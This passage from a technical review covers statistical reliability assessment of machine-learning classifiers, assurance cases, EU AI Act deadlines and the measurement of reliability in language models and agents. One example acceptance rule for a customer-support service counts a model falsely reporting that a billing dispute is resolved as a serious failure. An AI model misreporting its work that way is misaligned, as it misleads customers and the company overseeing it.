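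Dong and colleagues' CORONET comparison did not use outcomes from new patients. The held-out errors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come closer to testing the method's predictions, and it does badly on both datasets. It ranks the two CIFAR-10 networks in the opposite order from their held-out errors.

A better test would estimate λ from one set of records and then count mistakes on later images from operation. Zhao calls for this kind of validation, including comparing how well competing models of local variation predict failures in held-out operational data.

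Checking the method's prediction against newly labelled data is easy when mistakes are common but takes many labels when they are rare. Suppose the method predicts an error rate λ of 0.05%, and someone labels 20,000 new images to check it. The prediction implies about ten mistakes, and 16 or more would be good evidence that it is too low. If the true rate is twice the prediction, there is an 84% chance of seeing at least 16. But 20,000 labels are also enough to estimate λ directly, so the method would save labels only if its success on one model were a good reason to trust it on the next.

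## From misclassification rate to a claim about a system and a period of use

Even an accurate λ gives only the misclassification rate per input. The operator of an underwater vehicle wants to know whether the vehicle will finish a mission without a dangerous mistake. That also depends on how many inputs it classifies during the mission and on what the rest of the vehicle does with a wrong label.

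### Counting demands

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021), the first version of their paper, Dong and colleagues count one demand per object, when it first appears, because consecutive video frames are not independent. If the vehicle meets 200 objects and λ is 0.001, the chance that it labels all of them correctly is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. If each frame counted as a demand instead, a four-hour mission at 100 frames a second would contain 1.44 million demands, and the same λ would make a mission without a mistake practically impossible.

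Under this rule, the assessor must measure λ as the error rate on first views, when an object is usually small and distant, so a test set of clear close-ups would probably give too low a figure. The rule also ignores later frames, in which a detector may correct its first answer or lose an object that it had recognised.

An assessor can instead treat the whole encounter as one demand. In Pai's aircraft braking system, the detector processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in each image independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance that it misses the sign in seven or more images is 0.00005. Pai's limit is 0.0002 per taxi operation.

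As Pai acknowledges, successive images of one sign are not independent. Suppose that 1% of signs stand against a low sun, and that the detector misses 60% of the images of these signs. Its overall miss rate could still be 10%, but the system would fail to confirm about 0.67% of all signs, which is 33 times the limit. Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with dependent data. They would have to test whole encounters, because they can't detect this problem from the miss rate per image. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit, they would need about 15,000 separate encounters without a failure.

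### Failures that come in runs

Different objects can also share a cause of failure, such as murky water. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of dependence with two parameters. One is the failure probability, written here as λ, and the other is the probability c that a failure follows a failure. After a success, the next demand fails with probability (1 − c)λ/(1 − λ), which keeps the overall rate at λ. The chance of n successes in a row is

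(1 − λ) × (1 − (1 − c)λ/(1 − λ))ⁿ⁻¹.

If c equals λ, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − λ)ⁿ. The table gives its results for λ = 0.001.

| c | Chance of no mistake on 200 objects | Average number of mistakes in a mission that has any | Chance of passing 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 0.82 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.1 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 9.7 | 74% |
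| 1 | 0.999 | 200 | 99.9% |

The expected number of mistakes is 0.2 per mission in every row. Clustering concentrates the mistakes in fewer missions, so 0.82 is a cautious estimate of the chance that a mission has none. But a mission with one mistake then tends to have several, which matters if the vehicle can recover from one wrong label but not from ten.

An average over missions can also hide the bad ones. Suppose one mission in ten takes place in murky water, where λ is 0.01, and the model makes no mistakes in clear water. The average λ is still 0.001, and 91% of all missions are free of mistakes, but only 13% of those in murky water are.

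### What clustering does to test evidence

The last column of the table shows why clustering is a problem for assessors. At c = 0.9, it would take about 30,000 tests to reduce the model's chance of passing from 74% to 5%. An assessor can avoid this clustering by drawing each test image separately from the operational profile, but not by filming a few long missions. Salako and Zhao mention two other explanations for a clean record that are harder to rule out. The tests may be easier than typical operation, or the oracle may miss failures.

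At c = 1, a system fails on every demand or on none. A system with a failure probability just above 0.0001 would then have a probability just under 0.9999 of passing every test, however many were run, so further tests would provide no more evidence.

Salako and Zhao include this possibility in a conservative Bayesian analysis. The assessor states a prior distribution for the failure probability and a degree of doubt about independence, and the calculation assumes the least favourable kind of dependence. Salako and Zhao tried three priors, which gave 60% to 83% confidence that the failure probability was at most 0.0001. They assigned a 5% probability to positive dependence, where failures cluster, and 5% to negative dependence, where failures are unusually spread out. An assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain of the 0.0001 bound as failure-free tests accumulate. In the conservative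 analysis, confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Only the doubt about clustering causes the fall, and varying the doubt about negative dependence made no visible difference.

A simplified example shows how passing more tests can reduce confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of having a λ of 0.00005 and failing independently, and a 10% chance of having a λ of 0.0002. In the middle column, the tests are independent in both cases. In the last column, half of the 10% is assigned to a model with c = 1.

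| Failure-free tests | Confidence that λ is below 0.0001, if tests are independent | The same, with a 5% chance of complete dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| 30,000 | 99.9% | 80.0% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.8% |

Even the good model has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, while the completely dependent one is almost certain to pass. If a model passes them all, that is therefore a reason to check the tests.

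The fall towards zero also depends on assuming that no system is perfect. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the two analyses agree much better if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. This would be hard to justify for a neural network. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect model unlikely in any real application, because failures are so easy to find. The theorem also covers only testing without failures, and most classifiers will fail some tests. Salako and Zhao suggest extending it to testing with failures.

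### Failures per hour

Salako and Zhao recommend failure rates over time, instead of a probability per demand, for software that runs continuously. If demands arrive at an average rate of a per hour, failures arrive at a rate of r = aλ. For independent failures and a small λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−rt).

A vehicle that meets 50 objects an hour with a λ of 0.001 has an expected 0.05 failures an hour. Over four hours it meets 200 objects, and R(4) = e^(−0.2) is again about 0.82. If it meets 170 objects in the first hour, when it is close to a structure, and ten in each of the other three, the result is the same, because R depends only on the expected total.

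The hourly rate depends on the site as well as the model. At a site with 500 objects an hour, the same vehicle would have 0.5 failures an hour, even though λ is unchanged. Anyone who quotes an hourly rate should therefore state the number of demands per hour used to calculate it.

### From a wrong label to a lost safe distance

To find out how many failures a system can tolerate, engineers start from the harm that failures could cause. In a hazard study, they go through the system's functions, ask how each could go wrong, and record the causes and consequences. They then trace the chain of events from each cause to the harm. A fault tree shows how the causes combine. It has the unwanted event at the top and connects the causes below it through OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all must occur.

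Dong and colleagues do this for the underwater vehicle, from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance from the equipment. They don't give probabilities for the fault tree, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the vehicle mistakes a fixed pipe for a floating ball and plans a path too close to it. If λ is 0.001 and a fifth of wrong labels are dangerous in this way, the dangerous error rate is 0.0002 per object. A separate sonar should stop the vehicle, but fails 1% of the time. A thruster fault can also push the vehicle too close, with a probability of 0.0001 per mission.

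| Event | Gate | Probability per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wrong label among 200 objects | | 200 × 0.0002 = 0.04 |
| Wrong label, and the sonar does not stop the vehicle | AND | 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 |
| Thruster fault | | 0.0001 |
| Loss of safe distance | OR | 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005 |

The vehicle would lose its safe distance on about one mission in 2,000. The AND gate assumes that the sonar and camera fail independently. If sediment clouds affect both, and the sonar fails in 10% of the cases where the label is wrong, the probability rises to 0.0041 per mission, about eight times as high.

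### Setting the target

In civil aviation, the permitted probability of a failure depends on how severe its effect is. Pai's braking system only assists the pilot, so the loss or malfunction of its warning counts as minor, and the limit is 0.001 per flight hour. An earlier fault tree for the system allocated 0.0004 per flight to missed signs. There are two signs per flight on average, so the detector's limit is half that, or 0.0002 per sign.

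Where no such scale exists, Dong and colleagues suggest taking the target from human performance or from established principles of risk regulation. One principle is to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Another is that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) to existing ones, so it may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. A third, "minimum endogenous mortality" (MEM), is to compare the risk of death that the system adds with the existing risk in the age group least likely to die.

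Suppose human pilots of similar vehicles lose the safe distance on one mission in 5,000, and the operator accepts the same rate, 0.0002, for the autonomous vehicle. Thruster faults use up half of this. The permitted rate of dangerous labels is then

(0.0002 − 0.0001) / (200 × 0.01) = 0.00005 per object,

a quarter of the current rate. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 labelled objects without a dangerous mistake.

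Improving the sonar may be cheaper. If it failed only 0.25% of the time, the vehicle would meet the target with its existing classifier. The assessor would then need about 15,000 labelled objects and 1,200 tests of the sonar, again without a failure.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Estimating a rate of one in 5,000 to within 20% requires records of about 96 incidents, or 480,000 missions. Few operators of underwater vehicles will have that many, so the target may be a rougher estimate than the λ engineers compare with it.

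### Arguing the case

Developers usually present this reasoning to a regulator or customer as an assurance case, in which broad claims rest on narrower ones and finally on evidence. Dong and colleagues support the claim about λ with an argument structured around the four steps of their method. Each assumption then becomes a claim that someone has to defend. The last column of the table lists doubts that arose in applying the method.

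| Step | What the developer has to show | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the input space | Each cell has a single true label | The classes may touch, as in the Siemens square |
| Estimate the profile | The recorded inputs represent operation | Developers often balance their data |
| Estimate local error rates | The labels and the noise are realistic | The model's own vote labels the empty cells |
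| Combine the results | The formula gives the overall failure rate | For images, the weights count density twice |

This layout makes it easier for a reviewer to find a weak point, but it does not show how much each weakness matters.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) covers the whole development process in six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. It starts from the safety requirements of the complete system. At the end of each stage, developers add their evidence to a standard argument. They may also have to return to earlier stages, for example to collect more data if the model fails verification.

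Picardi, Paterson and colleagues describe a similar approach in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Their main claim is that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined setting, which good average performance does not establish. They want a separate team to collect the verification data, keep it from the developers until the model is final, and look for difficult and rare cases. Such data is good for finding faults, but the model's error rate on it would overestimate λ because the team deliberately includes a larger share of hard inputs than the component would meet in use.

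Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, object that AMLAS does not deal adequately with changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. They define reliability as performance that is "reasonably unaffected" by such changes, and propose an extension, AMLAS-r, that requires an argument for the component's reliability before deployment.

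This differs from having a low λ. A model that gets 5% of images wrong in clear weather and 5.5% in frost is barely affected by frost, but its λ is at least 5%. Another model, which gets 0.1% wrong in clear weather and 10% in frost, is badly affected, yet its λ is only 0.11% if one image in a thousand shows frost. An argument like that of Hu and colleagues is most useful when nobody can say how often frost will occur, since λ can't be calculated without that frequency. The developer still has to decide how large a change in performance is reasonable. Pai cites related work that uses people as the reference and derives requirements from image changes that do not impair human vision.

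### When a claim expires

An estimate of λ applies to one trained model used with particular sensors in a particular environment. If any of these changes, the assessor can often keep part of the evidence.

| Change | What the assessor must redo | What may still be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every local error rate, and the votes in empty cells | The profile and the human labels |
| New camera | The profile, the noise and the error rates | The structure of the fault tree |
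| New site or season | The profile, and error rates for new kinds of input | Error rates for familiar inputs |

A drift detector can show that the environment has changed, but the operator also needs to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Pai adds that a failure probability should refer to a period over which the inputs are expected to remain stable. A claim based on one summer's images, for example, might need renewing in the autumn.

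*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends regression tests after retraining to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Two versions with equal scores can still make different mistakes. If each gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong but they share only 60 of those mistakes, the new version makes 40 that the old one did not. Any of these 40 could be dangerous, so engineers should examine each one. Some of the evidence from the old version may still count. Salako and Zhao cite conservative Bayesian methods for cases where there is reason to believe that a new system improves on the one it replaces.

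In the process that Dong and colleagues propose, if λ is too high, developers search for the mistakes responsible, retrain the model and assess it again. In the earlier example with four cells, they would begin with cell D, which accounts for most of λ. If retraining reduced the error rate there to 2%, λ would fall from 0.0565 to 0.0075. But if the error rate in cell A, which receives half of all inputs, rose from 0.1% to 2% at the same time, λ would be 0.017. The developers therefore have to reassess all the cells, including those they did not try to improve.

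They also need new test images in each round. Bensalem and colleagues recommend leaving formal verification until less demanding searches no longer find mistakes, and then estimating reliability from data recorded in operation, since the developers can't foresee everything the system will encounter.

### What the rules require in 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article sets no numerical level, because the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). A provider could apparently comply by declaring the accuracy on a balanced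 test set, which may be very different from 1 − λ. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) adds that the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for some of these products, so Article 15 may not fully apply to all of them.

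The Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that would define "appropriate" more concretely. The law firm CMS names delays to the standards as one reason for the postponement. Lawmakers had considered linking the deadlines to the standards, but Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that they chose fixed dates instead. Providers may therefore have to comply before the standards are ready.

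The international standard IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for a complete safety function, such as stopping a vehicle before it hits something. For the software in that function, it mainly recommends development and testing methods that become stricter as the safety level rises. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses the use of AI in such functions, but as a technical report it provides information and sets no requirements. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing standards offered only high-level principles for learned components and left the methods to developers.

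Aviation separates hardware from software in a similar way. Pai explains that the guidance for airborne software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and instead calls for more rigorous development where failures would be more serious. Only hardware has to meet numerical limits on failure probability. Pai expects aviation rules to extend such limits to machine-learning components, as some regulators have already proposed.

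Neither the AI Act nor these standards currently require a measured failure probability for a classifier. A developer may still need one to show that the whole system meets a failure limit. In the underwater example, showing that the vehicle loses its safe distance on at most one mission in 5,000 requires a figure for how often the classifier makes a dangerous mistake.

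## Reliability of language models and agents

A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, can classify inputs by choosing one label for each. More often it writes an answer, holds a conversation or, as an agent, carries out a series of actions with software tools. λ is still the probability of failure on the next demand under a given operational profile. But the assessor must decide what a demand is and which answers are failures, and whoever checks the answers will make mistakes.

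### Demands, failures and judges

Zhao uses the example of a support service that answers customers' billing questions. A single prompt and its reply could count as a demand, but the customer wants to settle a dispute, which may take several turns. If 5% of replies contain an error, independently of each other, 26% of six-reply conversations contain at least one. Some of these errors won't matter because a later reply corrects them, so the assessor has to judge whole conversations. The assessor must also decide where a conversation ends.

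People may disagree about whether declining to answer is a failure. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, declines 15% and gets 5% wrong, while another never declines and gets 15% wrong. If declining counts as a failure, the model that always answers is more reliable (15% failures against 20%). If not, it fails three times as often. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often but also avoided fewer questions. These models gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which the human participants overlooked.

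Testers often use another language model as the judge. Such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or their own. The failure rate they report is

reported rate = λ × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − λ) × false-alarm rate.

If λ is 2%, a judge that misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers will flag about 4.5% of all answers. An assessor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for λ, but small mistakes in those rates can change the result considerably. If they took the false-alarm rate to be 4% instead of 3%, they would calculate a λ of 0.7%.

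A language model can also answer the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the formula for λ, I(x) becomes the probability of failure on x instead of 0 or 1. One answer per request still gives an unbiased estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each of 257 programming problems. It solved 47.1% with one attempt and 49.4% within three. If every attempt at every problem had a 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 85%. Nearly all of these failures are therefore systematic, and repeating the same requests would add little evidence about λ.

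Memory can make demands dependent, because a mistake early in a conversation can affect everything after it. Treating the whole conversation as one demand and clearing the memory afterwards largely solves this. If the service keeps its memory of customers between conversations, the demands are still dependent, and Zhao suggests models with a hidden state that changes over time.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their method HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". They define an LLM's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without failure, assuming the tasks are independent draws from the operational profile. A task can be a series of related prompts, but each task starts in a new chat.

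The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides these into subdomains, such as basic Python. If θᵢⱼ is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, the overall success rate is

p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ,

where Wᵢ is the share of use that belongs to the domain and Ωᵢⱼ is the subdomain's share within it. The reliability over n tasks is pⁿ. Because p is uncertain, the method averages pⁿ over its possible values. If p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, for example, the chance of ten successes is 22.8%, not 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7%.

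HIP-LLM assumes that results in one subdomain are evidence about the others in the same domain, but not about other domains. It gives the θs of a domain a shared prior with mean μ and strength ν, which works like ν imaginary test results. After C successes in N tests, the expected success rate, for given μ and ν, is

(C + μν) / (N + ν).

The prior matters mainly where data are scarce. With μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 14 successes in 20 tests gets an estimate of 81%, while one with 1,400 in 2,000 gets 70%. Data from the whole domain also update μ and ν, whose own priors have four parameters, a to d.

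An assessor rarely has grounds for choosing exact values of these parameters, so HIP-LLM uses ranges and repeats the calculation for many combinations. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. If the prior counts as one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails, the expected chance of heads lies between 4/14 = 0.29 and 6/14 = 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow.) The width of this range shows how much the answer depends on prior belief.

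Turning beliefs into ranges for a and b is error-prone. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. The expected rate is a/(a + b), so these ranges allow a = 8 and b = 4, which gives 67%, below the assessor's range.

### Four models and a change of task mix

The table gives the share of correct answers from four models on two coding collections, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading collections, BoolQ and RACE-H. The last row is calculated from the others using the paper's weights, which are proportional to the sizes of the collections, so reading makes up 85% of the assumed use.

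| Tasks | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Data science in Python (DS-1000) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Multiple-choice reading (RACE-H) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted average | 79.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

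GPT-4o's results on the two reading collections differ by 36 percentage points, so its reliability depends heavily on what people ask. Applying three task mixes from the paper to the table gives:

| Share of reading tasks like RACE-H | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% |

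The two models would perform about equally well for a user who mostly asks yes/no questions, but GPT-4o would fail more than twice as often as the other model for a user who mostly sets multiple-choice tests. None of these mixes of question types comes from records of real use, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave estimating usage profiles to other work.

The published curves don't match the table of results. According to the text, all four models have an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task and GPT-4o ranks second, but the table's figures give GPT-4o 68%, the lowest of the four. The curves for RACE-H also place Claude Haiku 3.5 last, although it has the highest score. With thousands of test results, these differences are far too large to be due to the priors. The effect of the task mix doesn't depend on the curves, because it is calculated directly from the scores.

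The HIP-LLM paper also compares methods on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 tests and the correct profile, a simple Bayesian estimate without shared priors was off by 0.8 percentage points. The estimates in HIP-LLM's range were off by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The 90% intervals were about six points wide, so these differences could easily be chance. With ten times as much data, some of HIP-LLM's printed medians lie below the lower end of its own 90% interval, which is impossible. The comparison therefore does not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how the prior and the profile affect the result.

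In one experiment on memory, testers posed about 300 BoolQ questions in a single chat, until the stored conversation reached about 200 kilobytes. They then represented dependence by raising the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and found that the overall results changed smoothly. This tests the effect of a change in the average success rate, but not the clustering of failures that dependence causes. HIP-LLM excludes long conversations and agents from its scope.

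### Miller's error bars and HiBayES

Two earlier methods also treat test questions as a sample from a larger population. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a report from the AI company Anthropic, uses classical statistics. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score and increasing it when questions are related. If a test has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages, and results for questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the score is about as precise as one from 270 independent questions. The standard error of an 85% score is then 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.1.

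Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose one model scores 85% and another 83% on the same 1,000 independent questions. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. But if only the first model is right on 4% of the questions and only the second is right on 2%, the question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of 0.8 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

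HiBayES (Luettgau et al., 2025) is a Bayesian method with the same hierarchy of domains and subdomains as HIP-LLM. It starts from priors that favour no particular value and gives one posterior distribution.

In their comparison, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that both methods estimate the probability of failing one task, not the chance of completing several, and assume that the test data represent use. The first limitation is easy to fix by averaging pⁿ over the distribution of p, where p is the probability of succeeding at one task and n is the number of tasks. The assumption about test data is a more serious problem, because changing the task mix moves GPT-4o's success rate by almost 30 percentage points, many times more than any of these error bars.

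### How often people ask, and how they word it

A profile of task types still omits differences within each type. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A tester who uses only one wording for each request could miss failures that occur with other wordings.

In November 2026, Zhao proposed splitting the description of use into two distributions. The operational profile P(d) gives the frequency of each request d. A further distribution, K(x | d), gives the frequency of each wording x among a specified group of users who make that request. It can also cover formatting, language and attached documents. Local robustness is then the success rate over these wordings:

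PR(d) = Σₓ K(x | d) s(x),

where s(x) is the probability that the answer to wording x meets the requirement. Like astuteness for images, this counts right answers, not merely unchanged ones. The overall failure rate is

λ = Σ P(d) × (1 − PR(d)).

For example, suppose 70% of customers ask for a refund and 30% ask for a copy of a bill. A fifth of the refund requests are confusingly worded, and the model fails on 10% of those and 1% of the clear ones. Its failure rate on refund requests is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it fails on 1% of requests for a bill, however customers word them, λ is 0.7 × 2.8% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.26%. Testing only clearly worded requests would give an estimate of 1% for λ.

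A random sample of real messages already reflects these wordings, so the split is useful mainly when the test set has too few natural wordings or when the developers want to know whether wording causes the failures.

Estimating K is harder than generating paraphrases. Each variation must leave the set of acceptable answers unchanged, and its frequency must match how often users write it. "Cancel my last order" and "cancel my first order" have nearly identical wording but need different actions. If the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests computing a lower bound on robustness over a set of plausible distributions, as Wang and colleagues do for image noise.

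### A sample claim about serious failures

Zhao also gives a sample acceptance rule, under which the company should accept the support service only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in less than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved.

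The formula for failure-free tests gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 = 118.3, so this takes 119 independent conversations without a serious failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to 188. A service that fails in 1.8% of conversations meets the requirement but has only a 12% chance of passing 119 tests in a row. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company would not accept the service. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give those figures.

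The figure of 119 also holds only if the judge is perfect. If the judge misses half of the serious failures, the same claim requires 239 clean conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, even a perfect service has only a 30% chance of passing. If many of the conversations concern one faulty policy document, they provide much less evidence than 119 separate disputes. A company that wants the same assurance for each of five languages needs 119 clean conversations in each.

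Nobody has yet tested the scheme as a whole. Zhao presents it as a research agenda, with invented numbers in the customer-support example. A test would have to show that the two distributions predict failures in later use, and that the 95% bounds hold about 95% of the time when conversations are related and the service keeps changing.

### A half-life for agents

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish one task, so its chance of success depends on the task's length. The research organisation METR measures length by the time a human needs. It reports each agent's 50% horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided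 it has not failed already. This is a constant hazard, and it gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate q is T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third.

METR measured a 50% success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25 between the two lengths. Ord considered this close enough to the ratio predicted by a constant hazard rate, given the noise. The hazard rate would be constant if tasks were chains of subtasks, any of which could ruin the whole, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success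 rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard for agents and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The parameter s sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

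| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. An assessor who needs 99% reliability therefore has to test the agent on tasks of the intended length, because the 50% horizon is almost no help in estimating the 99% horizon.

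### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

The newest analysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao of the customer-support example), disputes that these curves show what happens inside a task. It shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours and half have one of 15 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas squaring the one-hour rate would give only 20% for two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

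Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the explanations. Two runs carry twice the accumulated risk of one, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed equals the chance of completing one task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. In general, it is 2^(1/k) times as long for two runs and 4^(1/k) times as long for four. Ruiqi Zhao cites a study of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run. A constant hazard predicts a factor of four, so this result points to a rising hazard, with k around 1.6.

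Ruiqi Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no evidence of a falling hazard. It pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in the older data release, and for three of the five with enough data in the newer release. However, the newer result disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

All of this assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The effect appeared in three more experiments, including one with another model, gpt-oss-20b. Much of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

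The success rate for 24 steps was 87%, so squaring it predicts at least 76% for 48 steps. The actual rate, inferred from the published figures, was at most 22%. Asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, returned the error rate to that of a short task. This suggests that dividing long work into parts and checking each result could help, though arithmetic chains are very different from the work agents do.

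Recording when each run fails would give more direct evidence than comparing tasks of different lengths. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of method, following agents for up to 20 steps, recording when each first makes a "claim" that ends the episode, and modelling the chance of this at each step. Differences between agents can still make the average hazard appear to fall, because the most failure-prone agents drop out first.

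### Consistency and robustness of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, having excluded 24 τ-bench tasks with errors. They ran each task five times, and again with reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats.

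Most models worked well despite tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models, and the latest ones handled it modestly better. This supports Zhao's case for modelling how users word their requests. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and nobody measured how often users write that way. Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

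The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others scores 1 and has a λ of 50%. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each task scores 0.64, but its λ is 10%. The formula may partly explain why small models score well. Consistency is still useful to someone who can try each task beforehand and learn which ones to delegate. With only five runs, though, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of zero.

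Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, but deliberately excludes accuracy. The newer models are substantially more accurate, so they fail less often on these tasks and their λ has fallen, even though the score has hardly moved.

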